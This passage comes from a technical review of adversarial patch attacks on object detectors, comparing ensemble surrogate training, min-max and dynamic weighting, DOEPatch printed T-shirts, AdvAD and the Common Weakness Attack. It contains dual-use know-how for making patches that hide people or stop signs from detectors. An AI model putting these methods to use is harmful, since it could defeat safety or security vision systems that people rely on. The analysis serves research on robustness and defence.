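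| Much more training data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 4.7% | 21.6% |

Targeted success on held-out models with ordinary training was about a sixth of the white-box level. It also varied by architecture, reaching 10.6% on Inception v3 and 9.0% on GoogLeNet but only 1.7% on MobileNet. The patches often raised the target class's score without making it the highest, so the target reached the top five in about a quarter of cases. Adversarially trained models almost never chose the target class, but their accuracy fell by about 15 points.

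Pintor and colleagues found the same pattern across 127 public models, including the 15 in the table. They grouped the models by training type, so the large comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. When they applied random patches as a control, a model's accuracy closely followed its clean accuracy. With the trained patches the relation was looser, and adversarially trained models kept more of their accuracy than the trend predicted. The trained patches therefore do more than cover part of the image. But the comparison again lacks a single-surrogate patch, and the three surrogates are small, old networks, so a stronger ensemble might transfer better.

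### Ensemble patches for detectors

Wu and colleagues did compare ensembles with single surrogates. Their ensemble loss is

$$L_{\text{ens}}(p)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,x}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\max\big\{S_i^{(j)}(A_\theta(x,p))+1,\;0\big\}^2$$

where *A*<sub>θ</sub> pastes the patch with random changes θ, and *S*<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> is the score that detector *j* gives candidate box *i*. A positive score counts as a detection. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a box with a score of 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. For YOLO models the score is for the class "person". For Faster R-CNN models it is the proposal network's objectness score. The formula adds up all boxes from all detectors and doesn't divide by the number of boxes.

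The table gives AP for people in COCO images. Each column is a patch, named after its surrogates, and each row is a detector under attack. An "r" marks a copy that Wu and colleagues retrained from scratch, and a dagger marks a detector that the patch was trained on.

| Detector under attack | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | R50-FPN | R50-FPN-r | YOLOv2, then fine-tuned on R50-FPN | YOLOv2 + R50-FPN | YOLOv2 + R50-FPN-r | YOLOv2 + YOLOv3 + R50-FPN-r | Grey patch |
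|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 45.9 |
| R50-C4-r | 19.0 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 23.9 | 20.3 | 20.2 | 21.4 | 49.6 |
| R50-FPN | 21.5 | 31.5 | 23.5† | 25.4 | 24.2† | 23.2† | 23.3 | 24.2 | 50.0 |
| R50-FPN-r | 21.4 | 27.2 | 19.6 | 18.8† | 24.4 | 19.3 | 16.8† | 17.4† | 50.8 |
| YOLOv2 | 10.7† | 20.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 18.9† | 17.5† | 14.9† | 13.4† | 48.0 |
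| YOLOv2-r | 7.5 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 11.2 | 16.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 47.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 18.1 | 17.8† | 40.2 | 37.5 | 31.6 | 39.0 | 36.3 | 29.8† | 65.6 |
| YOLOv3-r | 25.7 | 36.1 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 57.5 |

The patch trained on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN together lowers the AP of the held-out YOLOv3 to 39.0, while the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone lowers it to 18.1. A grey patch leaves the AP at 65.6, so adding the second surrogate reduced the pattern's effect by almost half, from 47.5 points to 26.6. On the held-out R50-C4, the AP is 20.0 with the ensemble patch and 21.1 with the YOLOv2 patch, a difference too small to matter when retraining a network can shift a score by five points or more.

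The same ensemble looks helpful when the baseline is the R50-FPN patch instead. It lowers AP more than that patch does on all eight detectors, by 0.3 to 5.1 points. Averaged over the two copies of R50-C4 and the two copies of YOLOv3, AP is 21.0 with the YOLOv2 patch, 29.5 with the ensemble and 30.6 with the R50-FPN patch.

The three-surrogate result is even stranger. The patch trained on that ensemble left YOLOv3 with an AP of 29.8, even though YOLOv3 was one of the surrogates. The patch trained only on YOLOv2 lowered YOLOv3's AP further, to 18.1.

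Wu and colleagues nevertheless report that the ensemble patches were the most effective when transferred from COCO to two other image datasets, Pascal VOC and INRIA. This doesn't contradict the table, because they ran that test only on R50-C4 and R50-FPN, where the ensembles had already roughly matched the YOLOv2 patch, and not on any YOLO detectors. The result suggests that ensemble patches work well on new photographs and, in one of the tests, on detectors trained with different data, but it provides little evidence about new architectures. When Wu and colleagues tested several detectors on photographs of printed posters, the YOLOv2 patch gave the best AP results, ahead of the ensembles.

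### Five YOLO surrogates

*MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had more success with an ensemble. It trained patches on five detectors (YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and the "tiny" versions of the last two) and held out Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv5. The patches also had to resemble a chosen picture, which weakens the attack but makes the picture a useful control.

They tried two ways to combine the surrogates, minimising either the mean of the five confidence scores or only the highest. The table gives mAP on the INRIA person images, with the average over the three held-out detectors in the last column.

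| Patch | Faster R-CNN | SSD | YOLOv5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 55.75 | 63.30 | 62.80 | 60.62 |
| Trained on YOLOv3 | 50.81 | 60.53 | 61.49 | 57.61 |
| Trained on YOLOv3-tiny | 59.77 | 67.39 | 74.66 | 67.27 |
| Trained on YOLOv4 | 47.32 | 56.91 | 45.11 | 49.78 |
| Trained on YOLOv4-tiny | 60.85 | 66.16 | 71.32 | 66.11 |
| All five, mean score | 42.07 | 54.57 | 35.72 | 44.12 |
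| All five, highest score | 49.40 | 61.08 | 56.46 | 55.65 |
| The chosen picture, untrained | 60.66 | 66.76 | 75.07 | 67.50 |
| Grey | 61.75 | 72.05 | 81.86 | 71.89 |

The patch trained on the ensemble's mean score beat every patch trained on a single surrogate on all three held-out detectors. It led the average single-surrogate patch by 16 points, but the best one, trained on YOLOv4, by only 5.7. Most of the lead was on YOLOv5, which is related to the surrogates, and on SSD it was only 2.3 points.

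Minimising the highest score did much worse, and the resulting patch transferred less well than the one trained on YOLOv4 alone. With this loss, each image supplies a gradient from only one surrogate at a time. The patch's results on YOLOv2, YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny are within 0.4 points of those for the patch trained only on YOLOv3. YOLOv3 may therefore have had the highest score in most images and supplied most of the gradients, although Zhou and colleagues don't report how often each surrogate was selected.

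The single-surrogate baselines were probably undertrained. The mean-score ensemble was stronger than the dedicated patch on four of its five surrogates, although a patch trained on one detector should be at least as strong on that detector as a patch that must also fool four others. On YOLOv3, the ensemble patch reduced mAP to 31.39, compared with 55.44 for the patch trained on YOLOv3 alone. Some of the 5.7 points may reflect the ensemble's five passes per batch.

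When the ensemble-trained patch did not have to resemble a picture, the three held-out detectors scored an average of 39.42 against it, compared with 47.11 against AdvPatch, which was trained on YOLOv2. The two patches were equally effective on SSD. AdvPatch was far stronger on YOLOv2, reducing the score to 4.69, compared with 23.93 for the ensemble-trained patch.

Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect gains from more surrogates. If each of *M* models has an output with variance σ², and any two outputs have a correlation of ρ, they calculate the variance of the average as σ²(1 + 2ρ)/*M*. That would shrink towards zero as *M* grows. But the derivation counts too few pairs of models. The standard formula is

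$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\big(1+(M-1)\rho\big)$$

which, for positive ρ, never drops below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, going from 5 models to 20 reduces the variance from 0.6σ² to about 0.53σ², whereas their formula predicts a drop from 0.4σ² to 0.1σ². For closely related detectors, then, the returns from adding more should diminish quickly. Either formula describes how much the averaged scores vary. Neither one directly predicts how well a patch will transfer.

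### Why an average can lose to one good surrogate

The patch trained on the ensemble of YOLOv2 and R50-FPN transferred worse to YOLOv3 than the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone, but the measurements don't show why. The usual explanations are unequal loss scales, conflicting gradients and the limited capacity of the patch, and each can be checked against the scores.

If one detector contributes a much larger loss, training mostly follows that detector. The ensemble patch's scores fit this pattern, with R50-FPN as the dominant detector. They are within 1.6 points of the R50-FPN patch's scores on every detector except YOLOv2, and the ensemble patch is no weaker than that patch on R50-FPN. The ensemble patch loses white-box strength only on YOLOv2, where AP is 17.5 instead of 10.7.

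The formula makes such an imbalance likely because it adds up boxes without dividing by their number. At the resolution Wu and colleagues used, YOLOv2 has 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 candidate boxes, while a standard R50-FPN has about 20,000, even at the reduced resolution they used to train on it. Only boxes with scores above −1 count, so the true ratio could be quite different, and Wu and colleagues don't report the size of each detector's loss. The *MVPatch* ensemble, which did beat its best surrogate, avoids this problem by averaging one score between 0 and 1 from each detector. But its surrogates, images and patch design also differ, so the comparison is suggestive at most. Zhu and colleagues adjust the weights during training to keep models with large losses from dominating.

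**Conflicting gradients.** A change that fools one detector may make another harder to fool. The standard measure of this conflict is the cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04 for their five classifiers, so the gradients were almost unrelated. Unrelated gradients don't cancel out, but averaging them slows training. With four gradients of equal length at right angles, a step along their average makes half as much progress on each surrogate as an equal step along that surrogate's own gradient.

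Gradients from different detectors may conflict more. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied painted textures for simulated vehicles, which are related to patches but wrap around a 3D shape. When they gave TACO, an ensemble method designed for YOLO models, surrogates from very different families, it transferred less well than HTCA, which uses a single surrogate. They attribute this to gradient conflict, made worse by the small number of adjustable texture values. But the two methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate conflict as the cause.

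For flat patches, the best evidence of conflict between detectors comes from a patch that Wu and colleagues trained on YOLOv2 and then fine-tuned on R50-FPN. Fine-tuning raised AP from 10.7 to 18.9 on YOLOv2 and from 18.1 to 31.6 on YOLOv3, so it undid much of the patch's effect on these models. But AP on R50-FPN also rose, from 21.5 to 24.2, and conflict between detectors can't explain why the patch became slightly weaker against the detector it was being trained on. One possible cause is that the loss covers only the proposal network's scores at low resolution, while the test uses the complete detector on larger images.

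The scores are evidence against the explanation that a patch has too few pixels for one pattern to exploit the weaknesses of several detectors. The patch trained on YOLOv2 alone is the same size as the ensemble patch but lowers AP further on both of the ensemble's surrogates, to 10.7 against 17.5 on YOLOv2 and 21.5 against 23.2 on R50-FPN. So a better pattern for the pair existed, and the ensemble training didn't find it. Patch capacity could still become a limit with more surrogates, smaller patches or a requirement to look natural.

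The loss and the optimiser are therefore the more likely causes. Zhou and colleagues found their own ensemble loss difficult to minimise with Adam and had to change the learning-rate schedule. Retraining the YOLOv2 and R50-FPN ensemble with each detector's loss divided by its value at the start of training would test whether the main problem is the difference in scale between the losses. If it is, AP on YOLOv3 should fall from 39 towards 18. If AP stays near 39, conflicting gradients or a poor match between R50-FPN's loss and its AP would be the better explanation.

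## Choosing and weighting the surrogate models

An ensemble patch trained with equal weights can end up fitted to a single surrogate, as the scores for Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 and R50-FPN patch suggest. To counter this, an experimenter can reweight the surrogates or choose different ones. The best-known weighting method for patches is min-max weighting, which repeatedly shifts weight to the surrogate the patch currently fools least.

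### How min-max weighting works

Write *L*<sub>k</sub>(*p*) for the loss of patch *p* on surrogate *k*, and *w*<sub>k</sub> for that surrogate's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, state the problem as

$$\min_p\;\max_w\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(p)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w-\frac{1}{K}\Big\|^2$$

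Each training step first holds the weights fixed and adjusts the patch to lower the weighted loss. It then holds the patch fixed and moves the weights in the direction that raises the whole expression, which shifts weight towards the surrogates with the highest losses. The γ term penalises unequal weights.

Without the penalty, the optimal weighting puts all the weight on the surrogate with the highest loss. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes training unstable and the result less general. The *MVPatch* variant that minimised only the highest of five scores worked similarly and transferred less well than the variant that minimised the mean. A very large γ instead keeps the weights equal, which is plain averaging.

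For two surrogates, the best weight for the harder one is

$$w_1=\frac12+\frac{L_1-L_2}{2\gamma}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the losses are 0.8 and 0.3. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With γ = 0.1, the formula gives 3, which is above the maximum, so all the weight goes to the harder model.

In practice, the program moves the weights one step at a time. With γ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.78, the harder model's weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.70, then 0.87, then 1 if the losses stayed the same. During training, however, the patch changes between these steps, so the harder model's loss may fall and its weight may move back.

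The formula uses raw losses, so a detector can receive more weight just because its loss is on a larger scale. The effect of γ also depends on scale. If both losses in the example were ten times larger, even γ = 1 would give all the weight to one model.

### Tests on classifiers and T-shirts

Wang and colleagues test the method on small image classifiers in a paper later retitled *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*. Their attacks make faint changes to single images. The table gives success rates on four classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), with the same limit on the size of the changes.

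| Weights | A | B | C | D | Mean | All four at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.0% | 99.9% | 58.9% | 65.0% | 80.7% | 48.2% |
| Fixed at 0.08, 0.08, 0.54, 0.30 | 89.4% | 99.6% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 92.4% | 77.8% |
| Min-max | 97.5% | 99.6% | 92.6% | 94.2% | 96.0% | 90.2% |

Min-max weighting lost very little on the two easy models and gained about 30 points on the two hard ones. The middle row fixes the weights at the averages that min-max training settled on. These fixed weights did worse than weights that changed during training, so part of the benefit came from adjusting the weights as training went on.

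Across four ways of limiting the changes, the share of images that fooled all four models rose by an average of 40.79% relative to equal weights. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the paper reports a relative gain of 17.48%, but the four gains in its table average 19.27%. Min-max training took 1.31 times as long as averaging.

Although min-max weighting improves the worst case, it can also lower the average success rate, which is what tests of transfer usually report. Wang and colleagues applied it to images instead of models, training one perturbation for each group of ten CIFAR-10 images against a single classifier. On GoogLeNet, the share of groups in which all ten images fooled the model rose from 0.4% to 2.4%, but the success rate over individual images fell from 59.0% to 45.5%.

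In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the same objective to train a shirt pattern against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, simulating how cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves. Each detector's loss is the highest "person" probability among the boxes that overlap the wearer, so it stays between 0 and 1. With losses in this range and γ set to 1, the weights shift gently, because a detector receives all the weight only if its loss is 1 and the other's is 0.

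The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer but still found someone in ordinary clothes. Xu and colleagues added the pattern to the frames digitally.

| Training | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Against that detector only | 61% | 74% |
| Against both, equal weights | 32% | 60% |
| Against both, min-max | 47% | 53% |

Min-max weighting raised the attack success rate by 15 points on Faster R-CNN and lowered it by 7 on YOLOv2. When Xu and colleagues left out the simulated wrinkles, the gain was 16 points and the loss was 4. Both detectors are surrogates, so these figures measure white-box strength. Patterns trained on one detector and tested on the other succeeded in only 10% to 13% of frames. Xu and colleagues didn't test the ensemble on a third detector, so the results don't show whether it transferred better.

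### DOEPatch and the choice of surrogates

In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) trained patches on the INRIA person images against various combinations of YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone. They held out YOLOv4 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone for testing. The loss sums the "person" confidence of every box that scores above 0.4. Since γ is 0.1, one extra box per image is enough for the best weighting to put all the weight on a single surrogate.

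The table gives AP, with a dagger where the detector was a surrogate.

| Surrogates | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.68 | 87.00 | 91.04 | 94.60 | 90.53 |
| Random noise | 76.85 | 85.95 | 87.32 | 91.67 | 83.37 |
| YOLOv2 | 15.02† | 59.73 | 61.06 | 49.49 | 73.83 |
| YOLOv3 | 65.99 | 32.89† | 85.70 | 84.97 | 85.82 |
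| Faster R-CNN | 75.56 | 80.28 | 50.97† | 86.61 | 78.16 |
| YOLOv2 + YOLOv3 | 13.19† | 29.20† | 60.91 | 44.05 | 71.98 |
| YOLOv3 + Faster R-CNN | 59.64 | 45.09† | 47.10† | 74.23 | 73.48 |
| All three | 27.90† | 45.35† | 46.23† | 70.85 | 74.95 |

Adding YOLOv3 as a surrogate alongside YOLOv2 lowered AP on YOLOv4 from 49.49 to 44.05. Adding Faster R-CNN as well raised it to 70.85, a much weaker attack than with YOLOv2 alone. AP rose even on the held-out Faster R-CNN, from 71.98 to 74.95.

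Faster R-CNN did help, however, when combined with YOLOv3. Both were poor surrogates alone, but the patch trained on the two together was stronger than either single-surrogate patch on all three detectors not used to train any of them. The patch trained on YOLOv2 alone still beat the combined patch by almost 25 points on YOLOv4 and roughly matched it on the ResNet50 detector.

Min-max weighting may itself explain the damage to the three-surrogate patch. That patch left YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with almost the same AP, 45.35 and 46.23, as one would expect if training kept shifting weight to the harder of the two. Compared with the YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 patch, it gained about 15 points on Faster R-CNN but lost about 15 on each YOLO surrogate and 27 on YOLOv4. Tan and colleagues don't report how the weights changed during training, so this is a guess.

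The 5.4-point gain from YOLOv3 is also uncertain. The two-surrogate patch was stronger than each single-surrogate patch even on the model that the single-surrogate patch was trained on, so the single-surrogate patches could probably have been trained further. Each combination has only one patch, so the gain could also be within the variation between runs.

### DOEPatch against fixed weights

Tan and colleagues compared their min-max weighting with fixed weights for two of the ensembles. For the ensemble of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, min-max weighting lowered AP on the held-out Faster R-CNN only from 62.44 to 60.91. It lowered AP more on the surrogates, from 15.62 to 13.19 on YOLOv2 and from 36.27 to 29.20 on YOLOv3.

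The effect was much larger for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, where YOLOv2 is the held-out detector.

| Weight on Faster R-CNN | Weight on YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 82.66 | 50.29 | 78.41 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 82.71 | 47.83 | 76.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 82.06 | 54.83 | 78.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 66.08 | 68.85 | 72.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 40.25 | 76.45 | 69.88 |
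| Min-max | Min-max | 45.09 | 47.10 | 59.64 |

With equal weights, the result was close to that of a patch trained on Faster R-CNN alone. YOLOv3 had little influence until its weight reached 0.90, and at 0.95 it dominated. Faster R-CNN's loss evidently affected the patch much more strongly, which supports the explanation that unequal loss scales caused the similar failure in Wu and colleagues' ensemble.

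Min-max weighting did not make this imbalance worse, even though it gives extra weight to large losses, possibly because its weights can change. Once the patch has suppressed most of Faster R-CNN's boxes, nearly all the weight can move to YOLOv3, whereas fixed weights keep the same mixture throughout.

On YOLOv2, the min-max patch beat the best fixed weights by 10 points and a patch trained on YOLOv3 alone by 6. These margins may be inflated, because Tan and colleagues chose the step size for the weights by checking this patch on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. The comparison also omits an obvious, simple alternative, bringing the two losses to the same scale and averaging them. It doesn't include YOLOv4 either, so it doesn't show whether better weights would have prevented the damage there.

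### Printed DOEPatch shirts

Tan and colleagues printed the three ensemble patches on white cotton T-shirts at 30 × 30 cm. They filmed two people, one of them wearing the shirt, from 2 to 4 metres away in four indoor and outdoor scenes, and took 160 images for each patch. The table gives attack success rates.

| Surrogates | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet50) |
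|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 + YOLOv3 | 56.87%† | 33.75%† | 21.25% | 30.62% | 15.62% |
| YOLOv3 + Faster R-CNN | 35.00% | 28.12%† | 13.75%† | 25.00% | 8.75% |
| All three | 43.75%† | 20.62%† | 16.87%† | 21.87% | 6.87% |

The pair of YOLO surrogates produced the best shirt on every detector, even the VGG16 Faster R-CNN, which was used to train the other two patches but not this one. The order on YOLOv4 is less clear than in the digital test, since only about 9 points separate the best and worst shirts. Small differences are also unreliable because the images come from a few videos and resemble one another. The experiment included no plain or randomly patterned shirt and no shirt trained on a single surrogate, so it can't measure how much the ensemble added. In a separate test with YOLOv2, all three shirts failed at 8 to 10 metres.

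### AdvAD's opposite weighting

AdvAD, the method that Zhu and colleagues developed, changes the weights in the opposite direction. Each surrogate's loss is the average confidence of its boxes multiplied by a classification loss, and the total also includes a penalty for rough patterns. The weights α<sub>m</sub> start equal and then follow

$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial \alpha_m}$$

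The total loss is a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, so its derivative with respect to each weight is that surrogate's loss. The update therefore lowers a surrogate's weight more when its loss is higher. With losses of 0.8 and 0.3, starting weights of 0.5 each and η = 0.1, the weights become 0.42 and 0.47, which the program then rescales to 0.47 and 0.53 so that they add up to 1. Min-max weighting would instead shift weight toward the surrogate with the higher loss.

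Lowering the weight of a large loss makes sense if the loss is large because of its scale, but if it is large because the patch doesn't yet fool that model, the update reduces the weight of the model against which the patch most needs to improve.

The method made little difference in an ablation that removed one component at a time. The table shows mAP over all COCO classes for a patch trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, with SSD as the only held-out detector.

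| Version | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvAD | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
| Without dynamic weights | 23.90 | 29.66 | 32.18 |
| Without patch cutout | 23.84 | 29.90 | 33.10 |
| Without the classification loss | 23.32 | 34.23 | 30.29 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 25.04 | 37.81 | 31.87 |

Removing the dynamic weights raised mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as important. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance with a single patch. The choice of loss mattered more, but the patch transferred better to SSD without AdvAD's classification loss. The weights may have had little effect because AdvAD averages confidence over boxes, which reduces the differences in scale that they would correct. A small η could also explain the result, because it would keep the weights almost equal, but Zhu and colleagues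 don't report its value.

DOEPatch and AdvAD together provide three comparisons between adjusted and fixed weights on a held-out detector. Adjusting the weights gave gains of 1.5, 10.2 and 0.1 points, and the only large gain came from the ensemble in which one surrogate dominated under equal weights. Adjustment seems to help mainly when the surrogates' losses are badly matched. None of these comparisons shows that it improves transfer once the losses are on a similar scale.

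### Different surrogates, or more of them

Zhu and colleagues also trained AdvAD on other combinations of the same three detectors. A dagger again marks a surrogate.

| Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 + SSD | 33.09† | 33.87 | 21.00† |
| Faster R-CNN + SSD | 28.15 | 28.30† | 29.03† |
| YOLOv5 + Faster R-CNN | 23.61† | 29.27† | 32.08 |
| All three | 22.91† | 29.40† | 30.65† |

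The patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD attacked YOLOv5 more effectively than the patch trained on YOLOv5 itself and SSD. Training on YOLOv5 and SSD apparently favored SSD, so the dynamic weights didn't keep the two models in balance.

Faster R-CNN seems to be a useful partner here, although it weakened the three-surrogate DOEPatch. But each pair leaves out a different detector, so their held-out scores aren't directly comparable, and the three-surrogate patch has no held-out score. Zhu and colleagues chose YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN because that pair had the best average among the pairs and took fewer resources to train than all three. That average includes scores on the surrogates, so it doesn't show which pair transfers best.

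Comparing gradients is one way to choose surrogates before training any patch. In a study of painted vehicle textures, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair of candidate detectors. They started with the least similar pair, then repeatedly added the detector whose highest similarity to any detector already in the group was lowest. This selected YOLOv3, the transformers Swin-T and ViTDet, and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt. They argue that surrogates can be too different as well as too similar, because strongly opposed gradients are hard to combine, but their selection rule sets no minimum similarity.

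To deal with the conflicts, they divide the texture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Within each square, they transform the surrogates' gradients to be orthogonal and equal in length. They then add up the gradients, giving more weight to surrogates with high losses. The weights favour hard models, as in min-max weighting, but the transformation first removes the differences in gradient size. Single-surrogate versions of their method did poorly on very different networks, including the held-out RTMDet. This supports using varied surrogates for textures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule or the weights.

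*Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which covers ensemble attacks in general, also bases weights on gradients. It adjusts each surrogate's weight according to how consistent its gradient directions are and how much the surrogates differ.

Adding surrogates can also weaken a patch. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defence that uses a second network to generate random variants of a detector's weights. To test it, the developers trained patches to hide stop signs from the original detector and a number of generated variants, weighting each model equally. The table shows attack success rates when the attacker has access to the generator.

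| Variants used in training | Original detector | Full defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |

The full defence combines ten newly generated variants, so the attacker trains on samples from the same population as the targets. The learning analogy most clearly predicts a benefit from more surrogates under this condition, which detectors from different families rarely meet. Training on two variants helped the attack a little, but training on ten was worse than training on none. The developers attribute this to harder optimisation, because one patch has to hide the sign from more models. The patch also became much weaker on the original detector, which it had been trained on, and this fits their explanation.

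Adding surrogates therefore helps only if training can still find a strong patch for all of them. The best single surrogate to start from also varies between tests: it was YOLOv2 in *DOEPatch*, YOLOv4 in *MVPatch* and Faster R-CNN in *T-SEA*. An experimenter can put the surrogates' losses on a common scale and keep an additional surrogate only if the resulting patch does better on validation detectors than one trained on the best single surrogate.

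## Finding a patch that sits near every surrogate's optimum

Two patches can have the same average loss across the surrogates even though one may transfer much better, and reweighting the surrogates doesn't help to choose between them. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which looks for a patch where the loss changes slowly in every direction. The patch must also lie close to each surrogate's own optimum, the nearest patch that minimises that surrogate's loss. Using two YOLO surrogates, CWA lowered the average mAP of six held-out detectors to 12.4, compared with 37.4 for plain averaging. Nobody appears to have independently replicated this result.

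### From the loss on an unseen model to two aims

Chen and colleagues start from the loss that a patch *p* would have on some model *k*, which need not be a surrogate. Let *p*<sub>k</sub>* be that model's optimum nearest to *p*. Close to the optimum, a quadratic function approximates the loss:

$$L_k(p)\approx L_k(p_k^*)+\tfrac12\,(p-p_k^*)^\top H_k\,(p-p_k^*)$$

The first-order term is zero because the slope is zero at an optimum. *H*<sub>k</sub> is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In one dimension, suppose the loss at the optimum is 0.1 and the curvature is 10. A patch 0.2 away then has a loss of 0.1 + ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.3. Halving the distance would lower the loss to 0.15, and reducing the curvature to 2 instead would lower it to 0.14.

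Chen and colleagues argue that, averaged over all the models the patch might meet, the first term leaves little room for improvement. They therefore concentrate on the second, for which they derive a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-p_k^*)^\top H_k\,(p-p_k^*)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|H_k\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|p-p_k^*\|_2^2\big]$$

The Frobenius norm ‖*H*<sub>k</sub>‖<sub>F</sub>, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *H*<sub>k</sub>, measures sharpness. The bound gives CWA its two aims, a flat loss surface and a short distance to each model's optimum.

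An attacker can pursue these aims only on the surrogates. Plain averaging already lowers the surrogates' quadratic terms, since they are part of the average loss. The argument for CWA is therefore that the benefit of optimizing further for flatness and for closeness to each surrogate's optimum carries over to unseen models.

### How far the assumptions hold

The bound requires zero covariance between sharpness and distance, so sharper models must not tend to have more distant optima. Chen and colleagues justify this by arguing that sharpness describes the shape of the loss surface while distance describes its position, but they don't measure the covariance.

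Suppose two models have sharpness 1 and 9, and squared distances of 1 and 9. If the sharper model is more distant, the average product is (1 × 1 + 9 × 9)/2 = 41, which exceeds the bound of 5 × 5 = 25. If the sharper model is nearer, the average is only 9. Training on an average loss tends to produce the second case, because surrogates with steep losses draw the patch closer to their optima. An unseen model has no influence on training, so it could easily be both sharp and distant.

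The claim that the first term leaves little room for improvement is even weaker. Chen and colleagues support it with theorems about how a network's weights change during training, but in a patch attack the weights are fixed and the pixels change. Their own detector scores also count against it, because training on YOLOv3 alone evidently stopped well short of the best available patch. The YOLOv3-only patch left that detector with an mAP of 12.35, while the CWA patch, which also had to fool YOLOv5, left it with 2.32.

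The quadratic approximation is also less reliable for patches than for the faint image changes that Chen and colleagues mainly study. Those attacks change each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 255, but a patch can change a pixel from black to white. A loss based on the highest box score also has a kink wherever the highest-scoring box changes.

Measuring the distances directly would mean finding every surrogate's optimum, so Chen and colleagues use gradients instead. Near an optimum, the gradient *g*<sub>k</sub> is roughly *H*<sub>k</sub>(*p* − *p*<sub>k</sub>*), which leads to a second bound for *K* surrogates:

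$$\frac1K\sum_k\|p-p_k^*\|_2^2\;\le\;-\frac{2M}{K}\sum_{j<k} g_j^\top g_k,\qquad M=\max_k\|H_k^{-1}\|_F^2$$

The bound on the distances gets smaller as the dot products between the surrogates' gradients get larger. But the derivation holds only at the minimum of the average loss, where the gradients add up to zero. With two surrogates, the gradients there are either both zero or equal and opposite, and in the second case their cosine is −1 however close the two optima are. The bound therefore doesn't justify encouraging a higher cosine, as the algorithm does.

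The two aims also conflict mathematically. *M* contains the inverse of the Hessian, so it grows as the surface gets flatter, quadrupling when every curvature is halved. This loosens the bound on distance.

Chen and colleagues argue separately that closeness carries over from surrogates to unseen models. They assume that the models' optima follow a Gaussian distribution and that the surrogates are a random sample, then apply an F-test, which compares two variances. By their formula, with two surrogates, the test could distinguish two sets of optima at the 5% level only if one had over 161 times the variance of the other. Public detectors are also far from a random sample. The theory makes CWA plausible, but the support for using it comes from experiments.

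### One uphill step, then each surrogate in turn

Each training step of CWA has three parts.

1. The program saves the current patch, computes the gradient of the surrogates' average loss and moves the patch a short way uphill, which makes the attack weaker.
2. From there, it takes a downhill step on the first surrogate alone, after scaling that surrogate's gradient to length 1. It recomputes the gradient at the new point for the next surrogate, takes another step, and continues through the ensemble.
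3. It subtracts the saved patch from the final one and takes one larger step along the total movement.

For detector patches, Chen and colleagues use the optimiser Adam and call the result Adam-CWA.

The uphill step comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for training networks. Moving 0.1 from the bottom of a narrow valley with curvature 10 raises the loss by 0.05, while the same move in a wide valley with curvature 1 raises it by only 0.005. Minimising the loss after such a move therefore favours the wide valley, even if both are equally deep.

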